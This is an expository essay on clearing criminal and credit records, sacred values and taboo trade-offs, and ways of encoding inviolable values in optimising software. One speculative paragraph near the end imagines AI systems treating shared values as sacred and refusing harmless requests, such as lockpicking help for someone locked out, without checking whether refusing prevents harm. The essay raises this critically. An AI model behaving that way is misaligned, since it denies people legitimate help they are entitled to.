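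American laws on clearing convictions used to rely mostly on people applying to a court. States' rules are complicated, with waiting periods ranging from zero to 20 years and restrictions on the class and type of crime (Prescott and Starr, 2021, *Expungement of Criminal Convictions*).

A study of Michigan found that only 6.5 per cent of eligible people obtained an expungement within five years of becoming eligible. Within a year of expungement, recipients' wages were more than 22 per cent higher than their earlier path would have predicted, mainly because unemployed people found jobs and people with little work found more. Only about 7 per cent were rearrested within five years.

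Few eligible people applied to have their records cleared, which was an argument for making the process automatic. By 2020, Pennsylvania, Utah, California, New Jersey and Michigan itself had passed laws to do so. If clearing a record raises wages by a fifth, automatically clearing millions of records should greatly increase employment.

That inference assumes that people who applied were like those who did not. Someone who finds the forms, pays the costs and goes to court may be about to look for a better job anyway. The people who obtained expungements were also unusually law-abiding, so their low rearrest rate is weak evidence about the other 93 per cent.

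### Automatic clearance and employment

Agan and colleagues avoided this problem by studying records that disappeared without anyone requesting their removal. They linked court records from Maryland, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Bexar County in Texas to federal tax records, which show wages from every employer that files a return. The table summarises their three main tests.

| What disappeared | When | Comparison | Change in employment |
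|---|---|---|---|
| Charges that did not end in conviction, from background checks | Seven years after the charge | The same people's earlier trend | None detected |
| Convictions, from background checks in Maryland | Seven years after the case ended | The earlier trend, and places where companies may still report old convictions | None detected |
| Charges that did not end in conviction, sealed in Pennsylvania | From about 18 months after the charge, on average five to six years | People whose unpaid court fines and fees delayed the sealing | None detected |

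The first two tests rely on a fixed legal date that is unrelated to whether someone is ready to look for work. To increase the chance of finding a benefit, the researchers restricted the first test to people with no convictions, whose background checks should become completely clear after seven years. They also checked whether companies obey the law, using data from one large background-check company on more than 11 million charges. None of the charges without a conviction was more than seven years old.

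The Pennsylvania test is weaker, because the state sealed the records between June 2019 and June 2020 and the pandemic then disrupted employment for everyone. The Clean Slate Initiative's *New Research on the Labor Market Impacts of Clearing Non-Conviction Records* also notes that the research covered only the early sealing of charges that had not led to convictions, whereas the law also seals some low-level convictions after ten years. The Initiative supports automatic clearance, channelled funding to the researchers and worked with them, so hostility to the policy is unlikely to explain the disappointing result.

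Clearing records did increase gig work. Among people whose old records dropped out of background checks, the share earning money through gig platforms, mostly ride-hailing apps, rose by 0.4 percentage points within a year, from a base of 0.3 per cent. These platforms check everyone's record but ask little about employment history. The increase is tiny relative to the whole group, but it suggests that a record alone can keep people out of a job when there are few other obstacles.

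Two studies that Agan and colleagues cite found similar results elsewhere. New Zealand automatically sealed the records of people who had gone seven years without another conviction, and their employment did not improve. Employment also did not improve in Massachusetts after the state limited access to older records.

### Why applicants gained and others did not

The clearest test of the difference between the Michigan result and the later ones comes from San Joaquin County, California. Proposition 47, a state ballot measure, allowed courts to reduce certain old felonies to misdemeanours. Agan, Garin and Koustas (2024) report in *The Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions* that the county's agencies processed many cases in an almost random order, without any action from the people concerned. People who had probably requested a reduction had better employment afterwards, but the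 larger group whose records the county reduced on its own initiative did not.

In an earlier version of the study, *Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions*, Agan, Garin and colleagues (2023) also tested whether people failed to benefit because they didn't know their records had changed. Notifying some of them made no difference.

Selection could work in two ways. People who apply might have found better work even with their old record, in which case the Michigan study attributes to expungement a gain it did not cause. Or they might apply because a record is the main thing holding them back, in which case expungement does help them but would help others less. The San Joaquin figures fit either explanation, and under both, the average gain from clearing everyone's record would be much smaller than the Michigan study suggested. California's reductions also left a misdemeanour on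 the record, so they are weaker evidence about clearing a record completely.

Many employers do mind criminal records. Agan and colleagues asked 505 people with hiring experience about a well-qualified candidate who turned out to have been charged with a crime. Half said they would not hire someone charged with misdemeanour drug possession in the past year, even though the charge had not led to a conviction. When the charge was seven years old, only 15 to 25 per cent would reject a candidate who had not been convicted, and 15 to 35 per cent would reject one who had, depending on the offence.

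Employment also falls as soon as someone is first charged. Six years after a first misdemeanour charge that did not end in conviction, the share of people with any wages was about 6 percentage points lower than before the charge. Addiction or illness may explain some of the fall, but field experiments in which applicants differ only in their record show that employers respond to the record itself.

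The researchers suspect that a record does most of its damage before the law removes it, an effect they call scarring. Someone who loses a job or cannot get one while the record is fresh misses experience and takes temporary work with few prospects. Her employment history still shows this seven years later, when her background check is clear. The gig results fit this explanation, since platforms don't ask for an employment history, but the researchers did not observe scarring directly.

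Timing also mattered in two experiments on medical debt that they cite. In one, cancelling a debt more than a year after the patient took it on had no effect on financial distress or mental health. In the other, cancelling debts just before patients left hospital led them to use more health care afterwards and to receive more diagnoses of diabetes and depression.

If the scarring account is right, legislators should clear records sooner, but recent records are also more predictive. In the Bexar County data, a recent charge strongly predicted another criminal event within five years, even if it had not led to a conviction. Six years after their last charge, people were no more likely to offend than a random member of the population. This is the lenient comparison that Blumstein and Nakamura warned about, but it still shows that records predict less as they age. A law that clears records after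 seven years adds very little risk for employers, but it also does little for the people it is supposed to help. Clearing records immediately might help them far more, but employers would have to accept a larger risk.

Employment is also only one reason to clear a record. Tax data cannot show whether someone found a flat, volunteered at her child's school or stopped dreading background checks. The rental applicant with the ten-year-old conviction might benefit from having it sealed even if her wages never change.

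### What happens when a bankruptcy leaves a credit report

Removing a record has a clear effect in the credit market. When someone files for bankruptcy in the United States, a flag appears on their credit report for ten years. Musto used reports from the credit bureau Experian on 44,000 people with such flags, followed from July 1994 to September 1997, and a second sample of 100,000 people followed from 1997 to 2000. He compared people before and after their flags expired with other bankruptcy filers who still had flags.

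The gains were largest for people who already looked most creditworthy. When the flag disappeared, people with scores between the 40th and 50th percentiles overtook another 19 per cent of the population on average, and the combined limit on their bank cards rose by an average of $1,800. Card issuers rely heavily on bureau reports to decide who gets offers, so adding or removing information quickly changes how much credit people can get.

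In the years after the records were removed, the borrowers' scores fell, and they borrowed more and missed more payments than their scores before the removal had predicted. Musto calls the policy "market efficiency in reverse", because it makes prices and credit limits depend on less information. In his view, it exposes lenders to risks they would otherwise have avoided and also increases the borrowers' financial risk.

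Musto's data show harm, but not exactly what caused it. The flag may have marked people who were always going to be riskier, or the sudden offers of credit may have tempted them to borrow more than they could repay. As a second chance, a higher card limit may do a person less good than a job. He could follow most people for only about two years after their flags expired, so he could not say how they fared in the long run.

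Removing the same flag seems to matter much less to employers than to lenders. In *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2020) found large increases in credit limits and borrowing, but only "economically small" effects on employment and earnings. They compared changes over time between people who had filed for two kinds of bankruptcy. Flags for Chapter 13, under which people repay part of their debts over several years, disappear after seven years, while flags for Chapter 7, which discharges most debts immediately, last for ten. Yale Alumni Magazine reported that the study used data on several hundred thousand people from 2002 to 2011.

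Their explanation is that a bankruptcy record is useful to a lender but almost useless to an employer. In an earlier version of the paper, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Dobbie and Mahoney reported that hidden bankruptcy flags were strongly associated with later credit problems, after allowing for basic characteristics, but did not predict how people did at work. An employer can therefore ignore bankruptcies without judging applicants less accurately, which makes this the easiest case for a second chance. This may not hold everywhere, since in Sweden people whose defaults stayed on their credit reports for longer did have more trouble finding work.

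### Who paid for Chile's deletion of defaults

Musto studied flags that expired for a few people at a time, so lenders kept most of their information. In 2012, Chile made credit bureaus stop reporting defaults for 2.8 million people at once, about a fifth of the adult population. In *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018) used this change to study what happens when lenders can no longer tell many past defaulters from other borrowers.

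The researchers trained one model to predict borrowers' costs to lenders with the deleted defaults and another to predict them without. Deleting the defaults lowered predicted costs for people who had them, but raised predicted costs for otherwise similar people who didn't. Both changes were largest for poorer people with short credit histories.

People whose predicted costs fell borrowed 11.8 per cent more after the deletion, and people whose predicted costs rose borrowed 6.4 per cent less. Total borrowing fell by 3.5 per cent because the second group accounted for most of the lending. In the pooled loan example, nobody loses a loan and the cost to each person is small, but in Chile much of the burden fell on people who had paid their debts but had little else on file to show it. Many of them were poor.

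Liberman and colleagues estimated that the policy reduced total welfare under several assumptions about how lenders set prices. Their measure counts what borrowers and lenders gain from loans but leaves out any value Chileans place on a fresh start for its own sake, so it cannot settle whether the policy was a mistake. It does provide a rough estimate of how much was lost and who lost the most.

### When hiding a record leads to guessing

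A decision-maker who cannot see a record may look for something correlated with it. Suppose people with old defaults have a 20 per cent risk, and the lender can see which of two districts each applicant lives in. In the north, 16 of the 40 applicants have an old default, compared with 4 of the 60 in the south.

If the lender approves all 100 applicants, it makes 120. But the average risk is 11.6 per cent in the north and about 6.9 per cent in the south, so it can make 184 by refusing everyone from the north. The 24 northern applicants without a default, who would all have received loans when the records were visible, are now refused. Four southerners with defaults now get loans, while the 16 northerners with defaults are still refused.

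With the original 11 per cent risk, the north's average would be only 8 per cent, and the lender would still approve everyone. Guessing does the most harm when the hidden record is highly predictive, or when the decision-maker wrongly believes it is.

In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) tested whether employers guess applicants' criminal records from their race when application forms don't ask about convictions. They sent about 15,000 invented job applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after ban-the-box rules took effect, varying the applicants' race and criminal record. Companies that had never asked about convictions served as a comparison. Among companies that had asked, white applicants received 7 per cent more callbacks than similar black applicants before the rules took effect and 43 per cent more afterwards.

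Real differences in conviction rates could not easily account for a change that large. Agan and Starr think employers overestimated how many black applicants had felony convictions, and relied on that estimate once they could no longer check. The experiment also confirmed that the box was a serious barrier. Employers that asked about records were 63 per cent more likely to call back an applicant without a record.

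Callbacks are only the first stage of hiring, so the result does not show who got the jobs. *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"* (Doleac and Hansen, 2020) compared places that adopted the rules at different times. It estimated that the rules reduced employment among young black men without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points, or about 5 per cent. Many of those men had no criminal record, and the rules took away one way for them to prove it.

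This second result is less secure than it first appeared. Burton and Wasser (2024), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in how Doleac and Hansen had recorded the laws. After the corrections, the estimates from the survey behind the main finding hardly changed, but a second, much larger survey no longer showed a detectable effect on employment. Burton and Wasser could not explain why the two surveys gave different results. The evidence that employers discriminate at the callback stage comes from a controlled experiment and does not depend on these surveys. How much that discrimination reduces employment across a whole labour market remains uncertain.

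The rules have also done little for the people they were supposed to help. Rose (2021) studied Seattle's law in *Does Banning the Box Help Ex-Offenders Get Jobs?* and found no clear improvement in employment for people with records. One reason may be that a ban-the-box rule usually only delays the question. An employer who objects to a conviction can still withdraw the offer after the background check, as Target did with Carnella Times.

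Guessing is less of a danger when a law removes only old records, because employers can still see who has been in trouble recently. But Agan and colleagues found no increase in employment for any racial group when charges without a conviction dropped out of background checks after seven years. Employment among black people in Maryland seemed to rise after old convictions disappeared, but it had already been rising, and the researchers could not rule out that the earlier trend had continued.

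### Giving a second chance without hiding the record

A legislature could instead leave the old defaults visible and require lenders to disregard them after a certain age. In the example with two districts, the lender would have to approve the 20 applicants with old defaults, but it would have no reason to refuse northerners who had kept up their payments. The 20 loans would lose an average of 10 each, so the lender's profit would fall from 320 to 120, the same as if it approved everyone without seeing the records.

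Making the lender comply is difficult. It would know which borrowers cost it money and could find other grounds to refuse them, such as a short time at their current address. An inspector could check for this by comparing approvals among people with and without old defaults, but only if someone keeps the records. Deletion requires no such supervision, since a lender cannot act on a default it cannot detect. How well deletion works therefore depends on whether the lender's other information reveals the default.

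## Sacred values: what people refuse to trade, and how firmly

People treat sacred values as things that cannot be traded at any price, whereas legislators can debate whether making a lender disregard old defaults costs too much. Sacred values need not be religious. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) give examples ranging from faith in God to racial equality and, among radical libertarians, the autonomy of the individual. They stress that "sacred" describes what a community declares about a value, and that its members' choices may contradict what it declares.

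A trade-off is routine when neither side involves a sacred value, as when someone weighs a higher salary against a longer commute. It is taboo when a sacred value conflicts with an ordinary one. *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* (Hanselmann and Tanner, 2008) gives the example of a manager who must choose between improving poor working conditions and buying new production facilities. The trade-off would be tragic if the same manager had to choose between improving working conditions and cleaning up severe pollution, because people hold both values sacred.

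Hanselmann and Tanner asked 84 students in Zurich to make one taboo, one tragic and one routine choice, and to rate each for difficulty and unpleasantness on seven-point scales. Taboo choices, such as whether a flooded village should pay for flood protection or smarten up its square, were the easiest, averaging 2.34 for difficulty against 2.89 for a routine choice between two jobs and 5.25 for tragic choices. Yet students rated the taboo choices slightly more unpleasant than the routine one (3.28 against 2.90). Hanselmann and Tanner suggest that a sacred value works as a shortcut, because someone who refuses to trade it away doesn't need to weigh the options.

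Each taboo scenario showed only one of the two effects. The flood choice was easier than the job choice, and the workplace safety choice was more unpleasant. Hanselmann and Tanner reached the same overall conclusion in a second experiment with some revised scenarios. The evidence that tragic choices are difficult is much stronger, because the effect was large in both tragic scenarios.

### Why naming a price can break a commitment

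Tetlock and colleagues think people refuse to put a price on a child or a friendship because of what they call constitutive incommensurability. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the refusal, since people compare unlike goods whenever they shop, without shame. The idea comes from moral philosophy, and they cite Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Two values are incommensurable in this sense when comparing them undermines one of them or, as Tetlock and colleagues put it, when "to compare is to destroy". For example, part of being someone's friend is not having a price for the friendship, so a person who works out how much money she would give it up for has already damaged it, even if nobody could pay that much.

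If they are right, a planner who adds a weighted sacred value to a total of ordinary benefits cannot avoid causing offence by choosing an enormous weight, because people object to weighing it against those benefits at all.

People do trade sacred values for money. A parent who buys the second-safest car seat gives up a little of her child's safety to save money, but she never has to state the rate of exchange and may not know it. An institution that writes down an objective for a computer has to state the rate. Kleinberg and colleagues considered this an advantage of algorithms, because it exposes hidden trade-offs. But when a sacred value is involved, people may object precisely to having the trade-off made explicit.

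Tetlock and colleagues use Alan Fiske's theory of social relations to explain which things people protect. Fiske distinguishes relationships based on communal sharing, authority, equality and market prices. A trade-off becomes taboo when someone brings market prices into a relationship of another kind. Families share the care of children, so auctioning babies is taboo. People object to buying a way out of the draft because citizens owe military service to a legitimate authority, and to buying votes because democracy gives each citizen one vote.

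What people refuse to trade changes over time. Between the American Civil War and the First World War, paying a substitute to do one's military service stopped being acceptable in the United States. In feudal Europe land was sacred, until capitalists began buying it from landowners who were short of money.

### Experiments on taboo trade-offs

Tetlock and colleagues first tested who objects to which transactions. Between 1991 and 1994 they recruited 127 students from campus political groups and classified 90 of them as libertarians, conservatives, liberals or Marxist socialists. The students judged five routine transactions, such as buying a house, and nine taboo ones, including buying body organs, votes and adoption rights for orphans. On an outrage index from 1 to 7, the taboo transactions averaged 4.48 and the routine ones 2.68. The taboo transactions hardly annoyed the 12 libertarians,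 while the socialists disliked even some of the routine ones. A designer therefore cannot assume that everyone a system affects holds the same values sacred.

The students could also volunteer for a campaign against a fictitious ballot measure to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Liberals who had just read the taboo transactions rated their willingness to volunteer at 5.68, compared with 4.35 for liberals who received the request first. Conservatives showed a similar difference (5.46 against 4.48). Tetlock and colleagues call this moral cleansing. They think merely contemplating a taboo trade-off makes people feel tainted, and that people reaffirm the value in response. A simpler explanation is that reading the transactions made the threat of baby auctions seem more real, and the researchers accept that their design cannot separate the two explanations.

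In the second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital director. In the taboo version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or on other things, such as better equipment and higher salaries to attract talented doctors. Robert either decided quickly and easily, or found the decision very difficult and thought about it for a long time. The table gives the average reactions on seven-point scales. The punishment scale combines views on whether Robert should lose his job, whether he deserved punishment and whether the reader would end a friendship with him.

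| What Robert did | Outrage | Wish to punish |
|---|---|---|
| Saved Johnny quickly | 1.51 | 1.66 |
| Saved Johnny after long thought | 3.43 | 3.13 |
| Chose the other spending quickly | 5.14 | 3.35 |
| Chose the other spending after long thought | 5.71 | 4.13 |

Readers were more than twice as outraged at Robert when he saved the child after long thought as when he saved the child at once. They wanted to punish him almost as much as if he had quickly chosen the money. Tetlock and colleagues infer that people are morally suspicious of anyone who spends that long thinking about the dollar value of a child's life.

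Other participants read a tragic version, in which one donated liver could save either Johnny or a six-year-old boy. The effect of deliberation reversed, with outrage averaging 4.37 when Robert decided quickly and 3.18 when he took his time. Which boy he saved made little difference. People evidently accept comparisons between sacred values if the person making them treats the choice as grave.

Participants may have objected to Robert, the administrator who saved Johnny but was slow to decide, because comparing a child's life with money was offensive in itself, as constitutive incommensurability implies. Or they may have taken his hesitation as evidence that he might choose the money next time. Tetlock and colleagues offer something like the second explanation for why these participants were especially willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign, even though Robert had made the choice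 they approved of.

A hospital's scoring system would compare the child with the million dollars every time it ran, but a designer could guarantee that it always chose the child. That guarantee would satisfy people who feared a different choice next time, but not people who objected to the comparison itself. The experiment doesn't show how people would judge such a hospital, because Robert was a human decision-maker, and a program's hesitation reveals nothing about its character.

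### Predictive statistics that people think it wrong to use

Tetlock and colleagues also studied "forbidden base rates". A base rate is the frequency of something in a group, such as the share of houses in a town that burn down each year. It becomes forbidden when a careful statistician would use it without hesitation but a religious or political community finds its use deeply offensive. A person who ignores a base rate may therefore be making a moral choice rather than a mistake in reasoning. Courts make a similar choice when they exclude informative evidence to keep the procedure fair. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe and others have argued that courts should exclude base rates altogether, because justice concerns the individual.

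One experiment used a questionnaire to classify 199 students as racial liberals, moderates or conservatives. The students then judged an insurance executive who was deciding whether to cover homes in six towns. Each year, fire or burglary damaged 10 per cent of the houses in three of the towns and fewer than 1 per cent in the other three. Some students were told that the risky towns were 85 per cent black. Liberals who knew this agreed most strongly that the company should charge every town the same price, averaging 6.6 on a nine-point scale. Moderates given the same information came next, at 4.9. Liberals were less opposed to charging the risky towns more when those towns were mostly white.

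The liberals said that the company ought not to use the figures on risk even if they were true and profitable. They did not dispute the figures any more than other students did, and they did not claim that equal prices would make more money in the long run. Making a model more accurate therefore does not answer their objection.

A further 330 people played insurance agents in Columbus, Ohio. Accountants told them that a policy had to cost $100 in low-risk neighbourhoods, $200 in medium-risk ones and $1,000 in high-risk ones, or $430 if the company charged everyone the same. After naming a price for a homeowner in a high-risk neighbourhood, some participants learned that 70 per cent of the people there were black, compared with 10 per cent in the low-risk neighbourhoods. 27 of the 52 liberals then lowered their price, as did 9 of the 40 moderates and 2 of the 48 conservatives. Liberals cut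 their prices by $190 on average and everyone else by $22. Eleven participants raised their price, nine of them conservatives.

Scoring systems search for this kind of pattern. The lender that refused everyone from the northern district was using a base rate, and a model trained on addresses can do the same without anyone intending it. The insurance agents changed their prices once they learned what the numbers were correlated with. A model does not react this way, so a person has to look for the correlation and decide whether the information should still be used.

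Forgoing a forbidden base rate costs money, as giving a second chance does. At a uniform price of $430, homeowners in the low-risk neighbourhoods pay $330 more than their own risk requires. But the objection to the base rate is broader than the case for forgiving someone's own past actions, because it protects people from being judged by what happens to their neighbours.

The experiment is more informative about liberals because the researchers chose a statistic that offends them. In a separate test on 225 students, Christian fundamentalists were the most outraged by suggestions that chance events could have changed the course of Jesus's life.

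### Offers of money in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict

A student has nothing at stake when judging an imaginary hospital director. *Reframing Sacred Values* makes a related criticism, that much of this research relies on American college students who volunteered for it. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, instead surveyed people living with a real dispute: 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza, about half of whom supported Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

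Everyone in the experiments opposed the proposed compromises. The researchers classed people as absolutists if they also rejected any trade, however great the benefit to their own people. By this test, 46 per cent of the settlers treated the land as sacred, and 54 per cent of the Palestinian students treated both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return as sacred.

Each participant then reacted to one of three randomly assigned versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In the set shown to Palestinian students, the first version was a two-state agreement under which Palestinians would give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem. The second added a payment from Israel of $1,000 a year to each Palestinian family for ten years. In the third, there was no payment, but Israel would formally give up what it believed was its sacred right to the West Bank.

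People who merely opposed the compromise responded as an economist would expect, with less anger and less support for violence when the deal included a material benefit. Adding the benefit made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence. The researchers report the same pattern for deals that offered a life of peace and prosperity instead of cash.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. When the other side gave up something sacred of its own, the odds that an absolutist student would express intense anger and disgust fell by about half, and the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers fell by three-quarters. The researchers designed these concessions to add nothing material. In one deal presented to settlers, for example, the Palestinians gave up their claim to a right of return, but Israel would not have admitted any refugees anyway. The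 concessions also did not seem to make participants more confident that the deal would work.

This is the best evidence that people don't weigh sacred values as costs and benefits, because a cost–benefit account predicts that adding a benefit will never make a deal worse. But the deals were hypothetical, and the survey measured attitudes to violence rather than violent acts. The researchers could assign the deals at random but not the sacred values, so absolutists may have differed from other people in other ways, such as how far they trusted the other side. Someone who takes an offer of money as an insult may also be reacting to whoever makes it. Whichever explanation is right, a system that offers compensation to every objector could still provoke the same anger.

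### How far refusals bend

Absolute values make it hard to add up what people want. Suppose nine residents would pay $50 each to save a forest and a tenth says no sum is too great. The average is infinite, so the tenth resident has decided the matter for everyone. If another resident says the same about a hospital, there is no way to calculate which matters more, the forest or the hospital. Economists therefore have a practical reason to ask whether people who call a value absolute really hold it that way.

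Baron and Spranca's *Protected Values* (1997) proposed that the values people resist trading, particularly for economic gains, are absolute rules about actions rather than consequences. This would explain results cited in Baron and Leshner's *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), in which people with a protected value for forests said that destroying a large forest was no worse than destroying a small one. These people were also less willing than others to destroy one forest to save several.

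Baron and Leshner then tried to talk people out of their refusals. They read 50 students a list of 13 actions and asked whether any benefit could be great enough to justify each. On average, the students ruled out 57 per cent of the actions, and 90 per cent of the students ruled out letting a manufacturer dump its rubbish in a river. When asked to imagine a benefit that would make an action they had ruled out acceptable, the students could do so about half the time, but they withdrew only about 10 per cent of their original refusals.

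In a later experiment with 63 people, some participants had to think of exceptions to half of their answers. The share of absolute refusals among those answers fell from 48 to 34 per cent, while it hardly changed among the rest. In all, people dropped 17 of the 51 refusals the researchers challenged and kept 34, in some cases after naming an exception themselves. Most exceptions traded one thing for another of the same kind, such as some lives for more lives. The researchers hinted in the instructions that many people could think of exceptions if they tried, so some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

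Baron and Leshner also found that people refused less often when the harm was smaller or less likely. Someone who says that life is beyond price will still accept the small risk of crossing a street to collect a large cheque. When two protected values conflicted, participants usually thought that giving one up was not immoral. In 23 per cent of these cases they said that such choices could always be avoided, compared with 12 per cent when neither value was protected. Some people may find it easy to call a value absolute because they do not expect it to conflict with another.

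How firmly people refuse a trade-off also depends on how it is described. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often give way when someone presents a taboo trade-off as a routine or tragic one. Many objected less to a market in organs, for instance, once they believed that it would save lives and that nobody would have to sell an organ out of desperation. But according to the essay *Tetlock and Taboo*, 60 per cent still opposed markets in organs or babies when asked to suppose that the poor would receive vouchers or a high guaranteed income, or that every other method had failed.

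Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, argues that in war a taboo against a weapon may also stop restraining people when it conflicts with another norm. Dolan examines a proposal by the American general George Marshall to use chemical weapons.

Findings like these suggest that a sacred value restricts what people will accept in exchange but does not have infinite weight. People change their minds when they think of a competing sacred value, when the harm becomes remote or when the other side makes a comparable sacrifice. The survey in the West Bank and Gaza shows that offering more money can fail where those approaches succeed. Some researchers have concluded that sacred values are only "pseudosacred", which is a broader claim than the evidence supports.

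### Whether refusing to trade is wise

Refusing to trade can protect things that many separate trades would destroy. A citizen who sells her vote may leave both herself and the buyer better off, but if many citizens do the same, influence over elections comes closer to depending on how many votes each person can buy, and people who never sold theirs are worse off. A government that weighed elections against other goods could also find a reason to postpone them in almost any crisis, whereas a flat refusal to postpone them removes the need to win that argument each time.

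The economist Robin Hanson thinks that treating something as sacred leads people to handle it badly. In *We See The Sacred From Afar, To See It The Same* (2023), he starts from the sociologist Émile Durkheim's idea that a shared view of the sacred binds a group together. He adds a claim from psychology that people think about distant things abstractly and near things in detail. A patient who studies the details of her treatment may disagree with neighbours who see it only in outline. If they all view medicine as if from afar, they can agree about it, but they neglect the details that determine whether it works. In *The Sacred. with Arnold Brooks*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, he argues that people who refuse to consider prices and numbers in medicine will do a bad job of keeping patients alive.

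The scenario about Robert's hospital set Johnny's life against money that would have bought equipment and attracted talented doctors. If these would have saved four other patients, the trade-off was tragic all along, and the quick decision to save Johnny, which readers admired, led to three more deaths than the alternative. Yet anyone who wants to buy something sacred can use the same argument by describing the payment as hospital beds, so a hospital needs to check whether the money would actually save four patients.

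Baron and Leshner note that negotiators often pretend to hold absolute values as a ploy. In *Value Analysis of Political Behavior*, Baron argues that protected values are often moralistic, meaning that people try to impose them on others regardless of those people's true interests. He thinks reflection can weaken these values because they often come with false beliefs.

Hanson's criticism applies most clearly when people refuse to count what they hold sacred, which is different from refusing to sell it. A hospital can decline to put a price on a child and still compare treatments by how many children each one saves. People tend to accept comparisons of lives with lives, so making them would avoid much of the waste he describes. But a government could not decide from these comparisons alone how to divide its money among hospitals, schools and roads. That decision implies some exchange rate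 between lives and money, whether or not anyone works it out.

Hanson's theory could extend to AI systems, although this is very speculative. Developers commonly train them to be helpful, harmless and honest. If many different systems later had to cooperate, they might come to treat these shared values as sacred, for the same reason Hanson thinks human groups do. They might then refuse any request that sounded dangerous, such as when someone locked out of her own house asks how to pick the lock, and never check whether their refusals prevented harm. This assumes that Hanson is right about people, that the same pressures would act on machines and that training had instilled the values reasonably well.

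### Declared refusals and past choices

Suppose a community tells a road planner that it would not sell its burial ground for any sum. Records show that ten years ago the community let a water company run a main across one corner of the site, and the company paid compensation. A system that learns values from behaviour would treat the compensation as a price and offer proportionally more for the whole site.

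The designer has to decide whether to honour the declared refusal or the trade that people made in practice. She cannot settle this from the record. The community may have accepted the pipe because children were falling ill from dirty water, a tragic trade-off in which the compensation played no part. It may have sold the corner and regretted it. Or it may be less attached to the site than it claims. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies here too, since behaviour alone does not reveal which choices were mistakes.

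Baron and Leshner think people's behaviour should not automatically determine public policy, even though people who profess absolute values surely break them. Someone who finds she has violated a value may regret the act and keep the value, and she may want public decisions to follow what she believes on reflection. That is a good reason to treat the community's refusal as binding when it is offered money, but a weaker reason to assume the refusal covers every case. People who call a value absolute have often not considered a tiny risk to it or a conflict with another value they hold sacred.

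The planner could ask the community directly about those cases, such as whether the road may pass close enough to carry a small risk of disturbing a grave, or what should happen if the only other route runs past a school, where traffic would probably kill a child every few years. The answers could differ from both the declaration and the record. If the community still refuses, respecting its answer means building the longer or more dangerous road, and the people made worse off may not be the ones who hold the burial ground sacred.

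## Ways to represent an inviolable value in an optimising system

Once the community has decided how firmly it refuses, someone has to write the refusal into the road planner's software, commonly in one of four ways. The software can subtract a large penalty from a route's score for disturbing a grave (a finite weight), compare routes on their risk to graves before any other factor (strict priority), discard every route that would disturb a grave (a hard constraint), or discard every route whose risk exceeds some limit (a cap). These methods can lead to different routes, although each could be described as putting the graves first.

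### One choice under four encodings

Suppose there may be unmarked graves outside the fence, so every route risks disturbing one. Route A has a risk of 1.0 in a million. Route B has a risk of 1.1 in a million but costs $1,000,000 less.

With a finite weight w, the software scores each route as its savings minus w times its risk. B adds 0.1 in a million, or 10⁻⁷, to the risk, so the software chooses B if the extra savings of $1,000,000 are more than w × 10⁻⁷, which is true when w is below 10¹³, or $10 trillion. A designer who set w at $1 trillion, thinking that nothing could outweigh it, would get route B. A larger weight only raises the savings needed for the software to choose the riskier route.

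Strict priority is also called lexical priority, because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The software compares the risks first and considers the money only if the risks are equal. It picks A, and would do so even if B saved a trillion dollars. Two estimated risks are almost never exactly equal, so the money would hardly ever affect the choice. A planner under strict priority would also spend its entire budget on surveys if each one reduced the risk slightly.

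A hard constraint of zero risk rules out every route, including A and B, so the software has nothing to choose from. If the constraint instead forbids only routes the planner knows will disturb a grave, it permits both A and B, and the software picks B because it is cheaper.

A cap of 1 in 100,000 also permits both routes, so the system chooses B. That risk is small for a single road, but a national system that made a million decisions at that cap would disturb ten graves on average. Reducing the expected number to one would require a cap of 1 in a million, which permits A and excludes B. The right cap therefore depends on how many decisions the system will make, which the designer may not know.

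| Encoding | Route chosen |
|---|---|
| Finite weight | B if the weight is below 10¹³, A if it is above |
| Strict priority | A |
| Hard constraint of zero risk | Neither |
| Cap of 1 in 100,000 | B |

The encodings sometimes produce the same behaviour. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives the example of a traveller whose shortest path crosses an unsafe area. Strict priority and a cap of zero both send the traveller around the area because a completely safe path exists, while a penalty or a looser cap leads to a shorter path through part of it. When every path carries some risk, strict priority selects the least risky one, but no path satisfies the zero cap.

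### Why strict priority needs more than one number

A utility function gives each option a number, with better options getting higher numbers. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no such function can represent strict priority between two quantities that vary continuously, such as risk and money.

Suppose a function could give every route a number, with better routes getting higher numbers. For each level of risk, take two routes with exactly that risk, one saving nothing and one saving $1. The second route is better, so its number is higher, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. Gaps for different levels of risk cannot overlap, because both routes at a lower risk are better than both routes at a higher one. Every gap contains at least one fraction (a ratio of whole numbers), so each level of risk would have its own fraction. But all the fractions can be listed one after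 another, while the points on a continuous scale of risk cannot, so there are not enough fractions for every level of risk and the function cannot exist.

The proof depends on continuity. If the software records risk only in steps of 0.1 in a million, and no road can save more than $1,000,000, then any weight above 10¹³ always gives the same answer as strict priority. This works until someone measures risk more finely or proposes a road with a larger saving.

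Strict priority also conflicts with the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms acts as if she were maximising the expected value of a single number. The first axiom, completeness, requires that she can compare any two gambles. The second, transitivity, requires that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. The third, independence, requires that mixing the same third gamble into two others, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two she prefers.

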